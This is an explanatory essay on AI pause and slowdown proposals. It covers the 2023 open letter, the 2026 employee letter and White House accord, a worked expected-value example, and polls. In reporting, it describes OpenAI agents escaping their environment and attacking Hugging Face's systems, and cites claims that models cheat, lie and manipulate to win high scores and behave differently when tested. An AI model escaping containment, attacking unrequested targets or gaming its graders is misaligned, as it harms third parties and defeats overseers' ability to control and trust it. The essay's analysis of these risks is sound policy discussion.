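# Pausing AI development: the arguments for and against, and why they depend on the specific proposal

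## What people mean by pausing or accelerating AI

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to a defined kind of AI work, usually the training of more capable frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. The idea drew wide attention in March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. Researchers, legislators and the heads of AI companies have since proposed many measures under similar names, from bans with no end date to slowdowns in which the work never stops. The US government and part of the industry instead want fast development with few restrictions, mainly to stay ahead of China.

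### How developers make a frontier model

Work on a model begins with pretraining. A neural network, which is a program with a vast number of adjustable values, predicts the next piece of text or code in an enormous collection of examples. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the values slightly to reduce the errors. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, which is a large part of why developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do.

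Later training turns the resulting model into a usable product. People or other models grade its answers, or it attempts tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass tests. The training software then strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Much of the work on alignment happens at this stage. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Ensuring that it does so unchecked is hard because graders can only reward behaviour they observe.

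Inference means running a trained model to get answers or actions. Most pause proposals would stop training but allow inference, so people could keep using existing models while no stronger ones were developed.

Both activities use compute, the computing work that chips perform, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Recent bills set thresholds at 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) or 10^26 operations. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train its model GPT-6 Astra. More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, so people who draft limits tend to use compute as a stand-in for capability, though a rough one because better methods get more out of the same number of operations.

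Much of the urgency in 2026 comes from the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human involvement. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models already write most of the code at the major AI companies. If models also choose the experiments and design the training runs, each generation could help produce the next one sooner. In June 2026 two of Amodei's colleagues, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, wrote that AI was already speeding up AI development and that systems able to design their own successors might be close, as Quartz (2026) reported.

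How fast such a loop would run is uncertain. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and nobody can build chips as quickly as a model can write code. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an illustrative example in which it takes a year and a half at full speed to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The group describes itself as highly uncertain.

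### From the 2023 letter to the White House accord

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, while other AI research could continue. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures, but no leading lab announced a pause.

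The open letter was more exact about how long the pause should last than about which systems it covered. There was no agreed measure of "more powerful than GPT-4." The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy but gave no threshold. It also conceded that the letter's governance measures would take longer than six months to put in place. The signers therefore had a minimum length for the pause and a list of tasks, but no test for when it should end.

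The institute's next large statement, in October 2025, instead had an ending condition and no fixed length. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which is one sentence. The signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The target had moved from the next training run to a kind of system that did not yet exist, which probably made the statement easier to sign. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatories soon after the launch, and the institute's count later passed 134,000.

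In this debate, a ban usually means a prohibition that has no planned end date or ends only when a stated condition is met. The statement fits that definition, although Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. It doesn't specify who would judge that a consensus exists, or how a regulator would recognise beforehand which training run leads to superintelligence.

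The next letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was published by employees of frontier AI companies on July 28, 2026. The newsletter thezvi reprinted it the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* with 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, by one rough count. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

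The letter's signers asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that countries and companies would need if they ever chose to slow automated AI research together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter doesn't specify what would trigger the use of these tools, how much development should slow, or who would decide, so people with quite different aims could sign it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed despite opposing any stop, and promised to fight a permanent pause.

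Events that summer pushed some company heads further. A group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not, and Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Huang as saying "we don't need any new laws".

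President Trump refused within a day, blaming "negative forces" for the warnings and adding that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). By September 14 he was calling the concerns "a hoax" in a phone call, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, wrote that if the companies' unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and stop pretending to need anyone's permission. This amounts to accepting a unilateral pause, by one company or country alone, while rejecting government help with a multilateral one that binds all the main competitors. But the companies had complained that they would lose their position if they paused unilaterally.

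On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). None of these commitments limits how fast anyone develops AI, and the accord is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) consider it still unclear what they will do about AI (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

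### The range of positions

From the most restrictive to the least, the main positions at the end of 2026 look roughly like this, with one holder for each.

- A permanent ban. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar brought in the House version a day later. As The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains, the House bill would outlaw AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It also contains a pause. Nobody could train or modify systems above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff and its safety rules in place.
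- A long halt by treaty. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence since long before the current models, wants governments to agree to stop work toward it until someone knows how to make it safe. That could take decades.
- A conditional pause, which begins only when a stated trigger occurs. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday have worked out a ten-year stop to frontier training in which the United States and China each halt only if they can verify that the other has halted too.
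- Pacing, which means slowing the rise in frontier capability without stopping it. This is Amodei's position, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The word is slippery, however. The AI Futures Project also writes of pacing, and the first option on its list is a temporary pause on improving frontier models.
- Ordinary regulation without a slowdown. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and that whistleblowers gain a right to sue. Training could go on at any speed. The White House was still "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.
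- Deliberate acceleration. Trump is the most powerful holder of this view. His government's programme, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* summarises, removes regulations and promotes AI infrastructure and chip manufacturing. It also includes research on evaluating models and on biosecurity, so even this position is not indifferent to safety.

Positions on pausing or accelerating AI don't all fit neatly into an ordered list. Zuckerberg, for instance, thinks each company has a duty and an incentive to train at a safe pace, and objects only to companies coordinating that pace.

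### What the disagreement is about

Part of the disagreement is about how dangerous advanced AI is. Soares says expert estimates of the chance that it destroys civilization range from 2–20% to 90% or more, while Trump says robots will not take over the world. Nobody can settle this by counting past cases, so people argue from incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt there and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that a more capable group of agents with equally poor alignment could do catastrophic harm. The incident is good evidence of poor alignment, since the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The claim about catastrophic harm is an extrapolation, and whether such harm occurs depends on whether safeguards improve as fast as the models do.

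People also disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in July that many experts consider a runaway acceleration of AI research plausible within two years. The 2025 statement's organisers spoke of superintelligence in less than ten years. How useful a short pause would be depends heavily on which estimate is right. Amodei thinks a short pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous models.

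It is also uncertain whether rivals would stop. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposes a moratorium because he expects China to overtake the United States during it. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute answered this concern by arguing that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. That may well be right, but it doesn't support a ten-year halt. Fithian points out that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. According to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" in September but also talked of global efforts to govern AI, so it is unclear how it would answer a concrete offer. Companies face the same problem with each other. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) describes competition so fierce that none of them will slow down alone.

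Finally, delaying AI has drawbacks, which advocates of a slowdown often feel too. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Trump's concern is that the United States would lose its lead over China. Soares would presumably grant that people would die because of a delay and still want the halt, since he thinks AI is so dangerous that the cures are unlikely to reach anyone.

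## Why a position for or against pausing says little until the policy is specified

Two people can agree about the danger, the timing, the rivals and the downsides of delay and still disagree about a pause, because they have different pauses in mind. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may accept a treaty that imposes little burden and is easy to leave, while someone terrified of AI may oppose a stop that only the most careful company would obey.

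### Seven choices that make up a pause

The standard way to judge a policy under uncertainty is to list what might happen if a government adopts it, decide how good or bad each outcome would be, and weight each one by its probability. In symbols:

V(policy) = Σ P(outcome | policy) × U(outcome)

V is the policy's expected value, P(outcome | policy) is the probability of an outcome if the government adopts that policy, and U is how good or bad the outcome would be. Fear of AI mostly affects U and the probabilities of outcomes if the government does nothing. It doesn't provide the probabilities under a pause, and nobody can estimate those for "a pause" in general, because a six-month stop at three American companies would probably have quite different outcomes from an inspected treaty between the United States and China.

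Seven choices do most of the work in fixing those probabilities.

- What it stops. The target could be large training runs, automated AI research, the release of new models or the manufacture of chips. Stopping training does nothing about harm that people can already do with finished models.
- Whom it binds. This could be one company, one country or every serious competitor. Most arguments about China turn on this choice.
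- What sets it off. A pause might begin at once, on a fixed date, when a model shows some dangerous ability, or when a rival accepts the same terms.
- How long it lasts. Six months gives researchers little time, and gives rivals little time to catch up. Ten years gives both groups plenty.
- What ends it. Candidates include a date, a safety test, a regulator's approval and a vote. Without any test, a pause can lapse before anyone has learned much, or drag on after its reasons have gone.
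- How governments enforce it. Voluntary pledges, inspections of data centres, chip tracking, export bans and military threats have very different chances of working, and different side effects.
- What people may still do. Most proposals leave existing models running. They differ more over safety research on large models and over specialised scientific systems.

These choices interact, so it is hard to judge them one at a time. An example with invented numbers makes this easier to see.

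Suppose a US official believes that her country is two years ahead of its nearest rival, and that if it builds a dangerously capable system on the present schedule, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. Each year the leader pauses to work on safety lowers that risk by 3 percentage points. If the rival rushes and builds such a system first, the risk is 30%. She considers the cures and growth lost in each year of delay as bad as 1 extra percentage point of risk. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival would stop if the United States stopped on its own, and a 60% chance that it would keep to a signed agreement.

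Those beliefs give the following expected losses, in points of risk, where lower is better.

| Policy | Loss if the rival stops too | Loss if it carries on | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| US alone, one year | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| US alone, three years | 14 | 32 | 28.4 |
| Both countries, three years, no checks | 14 | 32 | 21.2 |
| Both countries, three years, inspectors catch cheating within a year | 14 | 18 | 15.6 |

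The 14 is the 11 points of risk left after three years of safety work (20 minus 9), plus 3 points for three years of delay. The 32 is the 30 points of risk from a rushed rival, plus 2 points for delay because the rival gets there two years later than the United States would have. A one-year stop leaves 17 points of risk and adds 1 for delay, for a total of 18.

The same official, with the same beliefs, supports two of these pauses and rejects the other two. The three-year pause by the United States alone is the worst option because it outlasts the country's lead, while the one-year pause doesn't. If inspectors catch the rival cheating on a treaty within a year and the United States then resumes, the result is the same as the one-year solo pause, which she would have accepted anyway. She has to be at least two-thirds confident that the rival will comply before a treaty without inspections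 beats doing nothing, but a treaty with inspections doesn't require her to trust the rival at all, provided that inspectors catch any cheating before the lead runs out.

"Against pausing" fairly summarizes the view of someone who thinks a pause would achieve nothing for safety, since she would reject all four as adding delay without removing any risk. Specifying the policy therefore matters most for people who think some extra time would help but some ways of getting it would backfire. From what participants have written, I would guess that this describes most people in the debate.

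Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, favored short, carefully aimed pauses but worried about very long ones. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. He also thought that without AI, civilization had a better than even chance of ending or sliding towards collapse within a century, most likely through engineered diseases. Both figures are guesses, but someone who accepts them has reason to fear both AI and a permanent ban on it.

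### The 2023 debate, in which few people discussed the same pause

Alexander was reviewing a debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. *Debate series*, West's announcement, said the open letter of that March seemed unlikely to bring about a pause but had drawn attention to slowing AI as a strategy, and that many uncertainties remained.

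In *What's in a Pause?*, one of the opening posts, David Manheim (2023) wrote that it is "not particularly meaningful to agree or disagree with a policy that has no details." He wanted to know what a moratorium would include, when and how it would work, and what governments should do next. He ruled out an immediate temporary pause, arguing that nobody could monitor it, and a halt by one company or country, arguing that it would give an advantage to the least responsible developers.

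Manheim called AI an emergency but said he knew of no concrete pause proposal he could support, because none had clear criteria, agreement from the main developers or workable monitoring. If a poll that month had asked whether he favoured a pause, either yes or no could reasonably have described his view.

Manheim wanted every country to immediately pass a law that would take effect in 2025. Nobody could then train or deploy a system larger than GPT-4 without a review by an international regulator, which could refuse permission. Existing systems would stay in use, and researchers could keep studying them. The restrictions would have no fixed duration, but the regulator would relax them for particular kinds of system as safety experts came to agree that those were safe. This proposal settles most of the seven choices, but "larger than GPT-4" is nearly as vague as the open letter's wording,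 and Manheim conceded that it was unclear how a developer would show that a system was low-risk.

Manheim supported his policy by citing harm that AI could already do, including a specialised model that could help design chemical weapons. One commenter objected that a pause on frontier language models would not affect specialised models. The reply was that governments need to track compute in both cases, which supports monitoring much more strongly than it supports stopping frontier training.

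Even supporters of a pause differed on what it should look like. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger endorsed a multilateral agreement but called for a long pause, arguing that researchers have little idea how to make smarter-than-human systems reliable and would have very little time to learn once such systems existed.

Alexander sorted the views in the debate into five types.

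The simple pause was the one the open letter requested, a stop of six months or so starting immediately. The organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for it, although several participants had signed the letter. Companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so they might lose nothing by agreeing. If the pause did slow them down, safety researchers would gain a little time, but careful companies would fall behind careless ones, and a compute overhang (computing capacity that builds up unused for training) could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended.

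A surgical pause would come just before AI became dangerous, when researchers have the most informative models to study, and would last slightly less than the leading lab's lead over its competitors. The lab could do this by itself. But nobody may know when dangerous AI is about to arrive or how long the lead is, and a mistake about either could waste the pause or let a competitor overtake the lab.

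Supporters of a regulatory pause would stop frontier work until an agency exists to approve new models, and then let approved work resume. Alexander classed Manheim's plan as this kind of pause. Regulators tend to block good things along with bad ones, as Alexander thinks they have with medicines and housing, but someone who fears extinction may accept that. A regulatory pause fails if a model can fool its examiners, or can do harm from inside the laboratory before they approve it.

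People who expect that tend to favour a total stop. Alexander thought a stop could gain a few decades. Countries outside the agreement could keep developing AI, and as training methods and ordinary computers improved, governments would have to restrict ever smaller machines.

The last type was no pause at all. Nora Belrose, who argued for it, listed ten bad effects that she expected from a pause. They are worth sorting by design, because five of them require some country to stay outside the agreement:

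- illegal labs renting hardware abroad
- the least careful researchers moving to foreign employers
- outside governments trying to leap ahead
- hostility between countries inside and outside the pause
- a deadline set by the outsiders' progress

A pause that bound every capable country would avoid these problems, if countries could negotiate one. Her other five objections would remain: officials might have to approve safety research, companies would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, enforcement would get harder as hardware got cheaper, and lifting the pause could become a culture-war issue at home and a source of conflict among the participating countries. The worry about safety research depends on what the rules allow, and Manheim's plan would exempt such research unless it involved building dangerous systems. The worries about loopholes and lifting the pause apply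 to almost any design. I think these are the more damaging half of the list.

Alexander quotes Manheim's reflections after the debate. Manheim was most surprised by how misleading the terms had been, and concluded that many opponents "were opposed to something different than what supporters were interested in suggesting." This is one supporter's impression of one online debate in which, as Alexander noted, most people posted a manifesto and then left. But Manheim is more credible than someone who only complained of being misread, because he also reported changing his mind in his opponents' favour. He now thought a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued, and that a naive pause of fixed length was more likely than he had assumed.

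Belrose also persuaded Manheim that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed pausing, and people who expected it to go badly mostly supported it. If the disagreement is mainly about predictions, a fully drafted treaty would clear up the misunderstandings but leave a real dispute about how hard alignment is. Manheim was cheerful about this because evidence can change predictions.

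### A mutual pause, answered as if it were unilateral

The confusion persisted in March 2026, when Alexander (2026) published *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue. A character called Supporter proposes that the United States negotiate a mutual, enforceable pause with China. Opponent replies that America can't pause unilaterally because China would race ahead. Supporter explains that the pause would be mutual, but Opponent keeps giving the same reply until someone cuts off the microphone.

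In between, Supporter guesses at what the objection might really be, and answers each guess with a different design choice. China might refuse to sign, so Supporter proposes an early offer. China might sign and then cheat, so the parties would monitor each other's data centres. People might lose the benefits of more advanced AI, so the pause would have agreed conditions for starting and ending. Or they might fear losing the chatbots they already use, so existing models would stay available. The answers are brief and some are optimistic, particularly the one on monitoring, but they do address the proposal being discussed.

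Many readers called the dialogue a straw man, saying that nobody argues like Opponent and that an article that makes one side look stupid won't persuade that side. Others replied that Supporter raises all the serious objections, and that Opponent sounds much like some prominent critics of pausing. Both groups have a point. The dialogue doesn't show how common the mistake is, and its title is far too strong.

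Readers also raised better objections than Opponent does. One is that China might sign because it is behind, then use the time to build up its chip industry, so a pause on training alone would still shrink the American lead. Another is that supporters can call for a mutual pause without committing to a plan in case China refuses, and some opponents suspect they would want to stop anyway.

Alexander replies that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. He quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which says it mainly wants an international pause under a treaty that China has signed, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book asks countries to declare that they would halt if others do. He also quotes David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, who describes a series of conditional agreements, first between companies and then between governments.

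The quotations show that the main campaigners are asking for a mutual pause, but the claim that "almost nobody" supports a unilateral one is less secure. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, has written that she personally thinks a unilateral pause would be safer than no pause, because foreign developers would lose the American research they imitate. She would prefer a global agreement, and her argument deserves a separate answer, but opponents who suspect that some campaigners would accept a unilateral pause have grounds for thinking so.

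The objection about China also fits some proposals perfectly well. Congress can impose the pause in the House bill only on developers within American reach, so the bill's supporters have to say what happens if China carries on. Supporters of the conditional halt that William Fithian and Wesley Holliday propose have a ready reply, because the United States would stop only once it could verify that China had. *Abstraction Equivocation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the general complaint about critics who object to a bill without reading what is in it. Its author accepts three kinds of objection as fair:

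- directional ones, for example that the danger is overblown and innovation should come first
- ones about implementation, for example that a bill defines superintelligence so loosely that it covers ordinary software
- ones about trust, which concern what a government agency will do once it exists

Only complaints about implementation depend closely on a bill's wording. Someone who distrusts every possible regulator can reasonably oppose a bill without studying its thresholds, though she should say that is her reason.

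### Objections to demanding details

Katja Grace, a researcher who wants the public to understand the harms of unchecked AI development, thinks her side worries too much about policy design. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She adds that rules that go wrong will very often just slow AI more than intended, which she counts as the same small harm. She also sees little risk that a society that stopped AI would go an extremely long time without restarting it, because people won't forget about a technology that valuable.

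If she is right, the direction of a policy matters far more than its details, and "for pausing" is informative on its own. Her premise about restarting is contested, and some people fear that a pause would become permanent. But we can grant the premise to see how far it goes, and assume that delay does no harm in the earlier example of the official.

| Policy | Loss with delay counted | Loss with delay free |
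|---|---|---|
| No pause | 20 | 20 |
| US alone, one year | 18 | 17 |
| US alone, three years | 28.4 | 26.2 |
| Both countries, three years, no checks | 21.2 | 18.6 |
| Both countries, three years, with checks | 15.6 | 13.4 |

Only the verdict on the treaty without checks changes. It is now better than doing nothing, so on Grace's view it would be a mistake to delay it until the inspection regime was perfect. The three-year solo pause remains the worst option because its main harm is handing the lead to a rival in a hurry, not delay. Grace's argument works against people who oppose a pause for fear of slowing AI too much, but not against those who fear that a particular pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She says only that bad rules will "very often" amount to extra slowing, which leaves room for exceptions.

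Her case is stronger when the choice is between a rough restriction and none, as it often is in a legislature. In *'I told you so' will be too late* (The Irish Times, 2026), Martin Wolf similarly argues that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, possibly huge and hard to contain. He says the remaining question is how to do it effectively, which he expects to be hard both practically and politically. Someone can decide to slow down before designing the policy, as Wolf does, so long as they then design it.

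Details split coalitions, which gives campaigners another reason to keep their proposals broad. The best example is the employees' letter of July 2026, whose wide support thezvi credits to careful omissions. The drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, wrote of pacing instead of pausing, and did not spell out the full extent of the danger.

But the letter's request for tools was specific enough for an official to accept or reject. The drafters left open only the later decision about using them. Specifying the next step but not the one after it seems a good way to build a coalition, and is quite different from offering a slogan that each supporter interprets differently. It does postpone the signers' argument about using the tools until the tools exist.

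Broad language also gives opponents an easy reply. After the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, the technology critic Ed Zitron complained in a BBC journalist's analysis, republished by MyJoyOnline, that nobody had given "a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means." This was somewhat unfair to Dario Amodei, who had proposed embedded evaluators, common limits agreed between companies, and talks with other governments. But Zitron had a point about the missing quantities, because Amodei's three steps included no rate of progress that a company could be shown to have exceeded.

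The last objection is that working out a treaty takes years, while the danger may arrive sooner and anyone who benefits from delay can always ask for one more detail. Elmore would pause first and sort out the technicalities afterwards. Manheim shares her urgency. He insists that allowing unrestricted development is as much a choice as the most extreme response, and that a decision to move slowly "needs to be justified, not excused." The demand for details therefore applies to opponents of a pause too, because carrying on as now is also a policy about who may build what and what would make them stop.

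Manheim's solution is to start with the steps that don't depend on a final agreement. Governments could register large models, enforce existing law against harmful uses, and pass a ban that takes effect on a set date unless an international review system is in place. He compares this to fitting sprinklers when people can't yet agree that there is a fire. A regulator could fill in other details later, and he thinks it would have to, because changes in technology would soon make any fixed rule outdated.

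A pause can't quite start before it is defined, however, because somebody has to tell the companies which training runs to stop. The worked example suggests a rough minimum for what a bill or treaty should specify: what it stops, whom it binds, how long it can last if rivals carry on, and who checks compliance. Those choices can turn a helpful pause into a harmful one, which is probably not true, or less often true, of the exact compute threshold or the name of the agency.

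Alexander's approach at the end of 2026 is a reasonable compromise. In *Open Thread 462* he asks readers to support all the AI recommendations of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and to press for one in particular, a cap on the speed of automated AI research. He admits that the cap is so far only a vague possible future action. Supporting it now is a bet that pressure will lead to a proper draft, and makes sense only if supporters are willing to read that draft and change their minds.

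### What polls and local votes can tell legislators

Large majorities of Americans favour slower AI development when pollsters ask about it in broad terms. In July 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In October 2026 the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the current pace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The difference between 72% and 64% doesn't show that concern fell, because YouGov asked what people wanted, AP and NORC asked how they judged the current pace, and the samples differed.

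People agree less when the questions get more specific. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports on a poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted December 12–15, 2025, with a margin of error of 3 points. In that poll, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage potential risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. When voters were asked who should oversee AI, the largest share, 28%, chose the technology industry itself, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About 1 in 10 wanted no regulation.

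YouGov's survey for CBS News is more useful because it covered both stopping and slowing AI development. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on September 16–18, 2026, just after Amodei called for a slowdown, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow development but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China.

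These answers are compatible only under some policies. A slowdown that China joined would satisfy both wishes. A short slowdown by the United States alone might too, if its lead is long enough. A ten-year unilateral halt would satisfy neither the people who oppose a stop nor those who want to stay ahead. Respondents didn't choose between these designs, so supporters and opponents of a treaty can both quote the survey.

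It is also unclear what people have in mind when they answer. Luisa Rodriguez's impression, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), is that many take "slow down AI" to mean switching off ChatGPT, whereas a stop to stronger models would leave today's in use. If she is right, support for a complete stop might rise if pollsters explained that existing models would stay, and might fall again if they explained that medical advances would be lost. The wording could also influence answers. Fox's pollsters attached a reason to each option, so someone who wanted careful development *in order to* stay ahead of China had no obvious answer to give.

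In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, the Los Angeles Times reports. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Some of the support for slowing AI may therefore come from people who mainly fear for their jobs. A pause on training would help them less than they might expect, because employers could keep finding uses for existing models.

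The most concrete choices Americans have faced about AI concern data centres. In an October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones in the country, and a larger share opposed them in their own communities, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. One-third saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction. Since about twice as many people opposed new data centres as saw a high risk of extinction, many opponents must have other reasons.

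CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states on the November 3, 2026 ballot that would restrict data center construction in various ways, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that the industry lost almost all of them. These votes are better evidence of commitment than a poll, because voters were deciding on actual measures and will live with the results. But the opponents' usual complaints were about electricity bills and water and air pollution, and a company that one town turns away can build in another. The votes show that people will restrict the industry when its burdens fall on them, but are weak evidence of whether the same people would back a compute limit or a treaty with China.

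The July letter is the closest thing to such evidence for researchers, but it is a petition, with no random sample and no way to register disagreement. The signatures show that many employees of frontier companies want tools for slowing AI to exist. About nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign. They may have disagreed, wanted something stronger, missed the letter, or not wanted their names on a public list.

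## How extra time could make AI safer, and when it would help most

The main argument for a pause is that extra time would make AI safer. It has four steps: a pause delays dangerous systems, researchers and governments use the delay, their methods get better, and the better methods lower the risk. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

A pause gains time only if dangerous systems arrive later than they otherwise would. A company that stops for six months when it had no large training run planned gains nothing, and neither does a country whose rival builds the same system on the original date. Someone also has to spend the time on safety. Companies that stop training might move their chips and staff to selling existing models, and a carelessly drafted rule could forbid the experiments that safety researchers need most. The safety problems also have to be solvable with the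 amount of work the pause allows, and nobody can promise that alignment is. Finally, whoever builds the dangerous system has to apply the new methods, and the methods have to work on a stronger model than any researchers tested them on.

That last step can fail for ordinary reasons. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the company's chats with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic already had the filters, so more research would not have helped.

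### What people would do with the time

According to The Indian Express, Amodei would use the extra time to improve day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. Other supporters of a slowdown would also use it for computer security and lawmaking. These jobs need different things, and only some of them are easier with stronger models to study.

Alignment research is the most open-ended use of extra time. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano, who co-invented the technique of training models on human ratings, thinks nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. Researchers would use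 a pause to look for training methods without this flaw, but they might find one within a year or still have none after twenty.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, matters because an honest model can give the same answers as one that has merely recognised that it is being tested. If researchers could reliably tell the two apart by examining their internals, they would depend much less on catching bad behaviour.

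The benefit of more time for testing is easier to predict, since testers have longer to find faults before release. But the tests have to be good. Anthropic warned in November that results can change with details as small as the order of the answer options, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Its researchers also pointed out that a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but would fail people who need help.

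One delay has already given companies time to improve their security. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. In the meantime it offered them only to selected partners, who could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had similar tools. In a reply reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that many companies secured their systems this way and that Anthropic probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. This is his own account in defence of his company, and Anthropic held back a release rather than a training run. Still, unlike most pause proposals, the delay had a clear purpose and partners who knew how to use the time.

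Lawmaking mostly takes calendar time, since legislators can draft reporting rules and hire inspectors without a stronger model. Even a nuclear arms treaty between two countries can take three or four years to negotiate, after years spent getting talks started. A twelve-month pause is therefore too short to set up a complete international system, unless governments start well before the pause begins.

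### Whether safety work is keeping up

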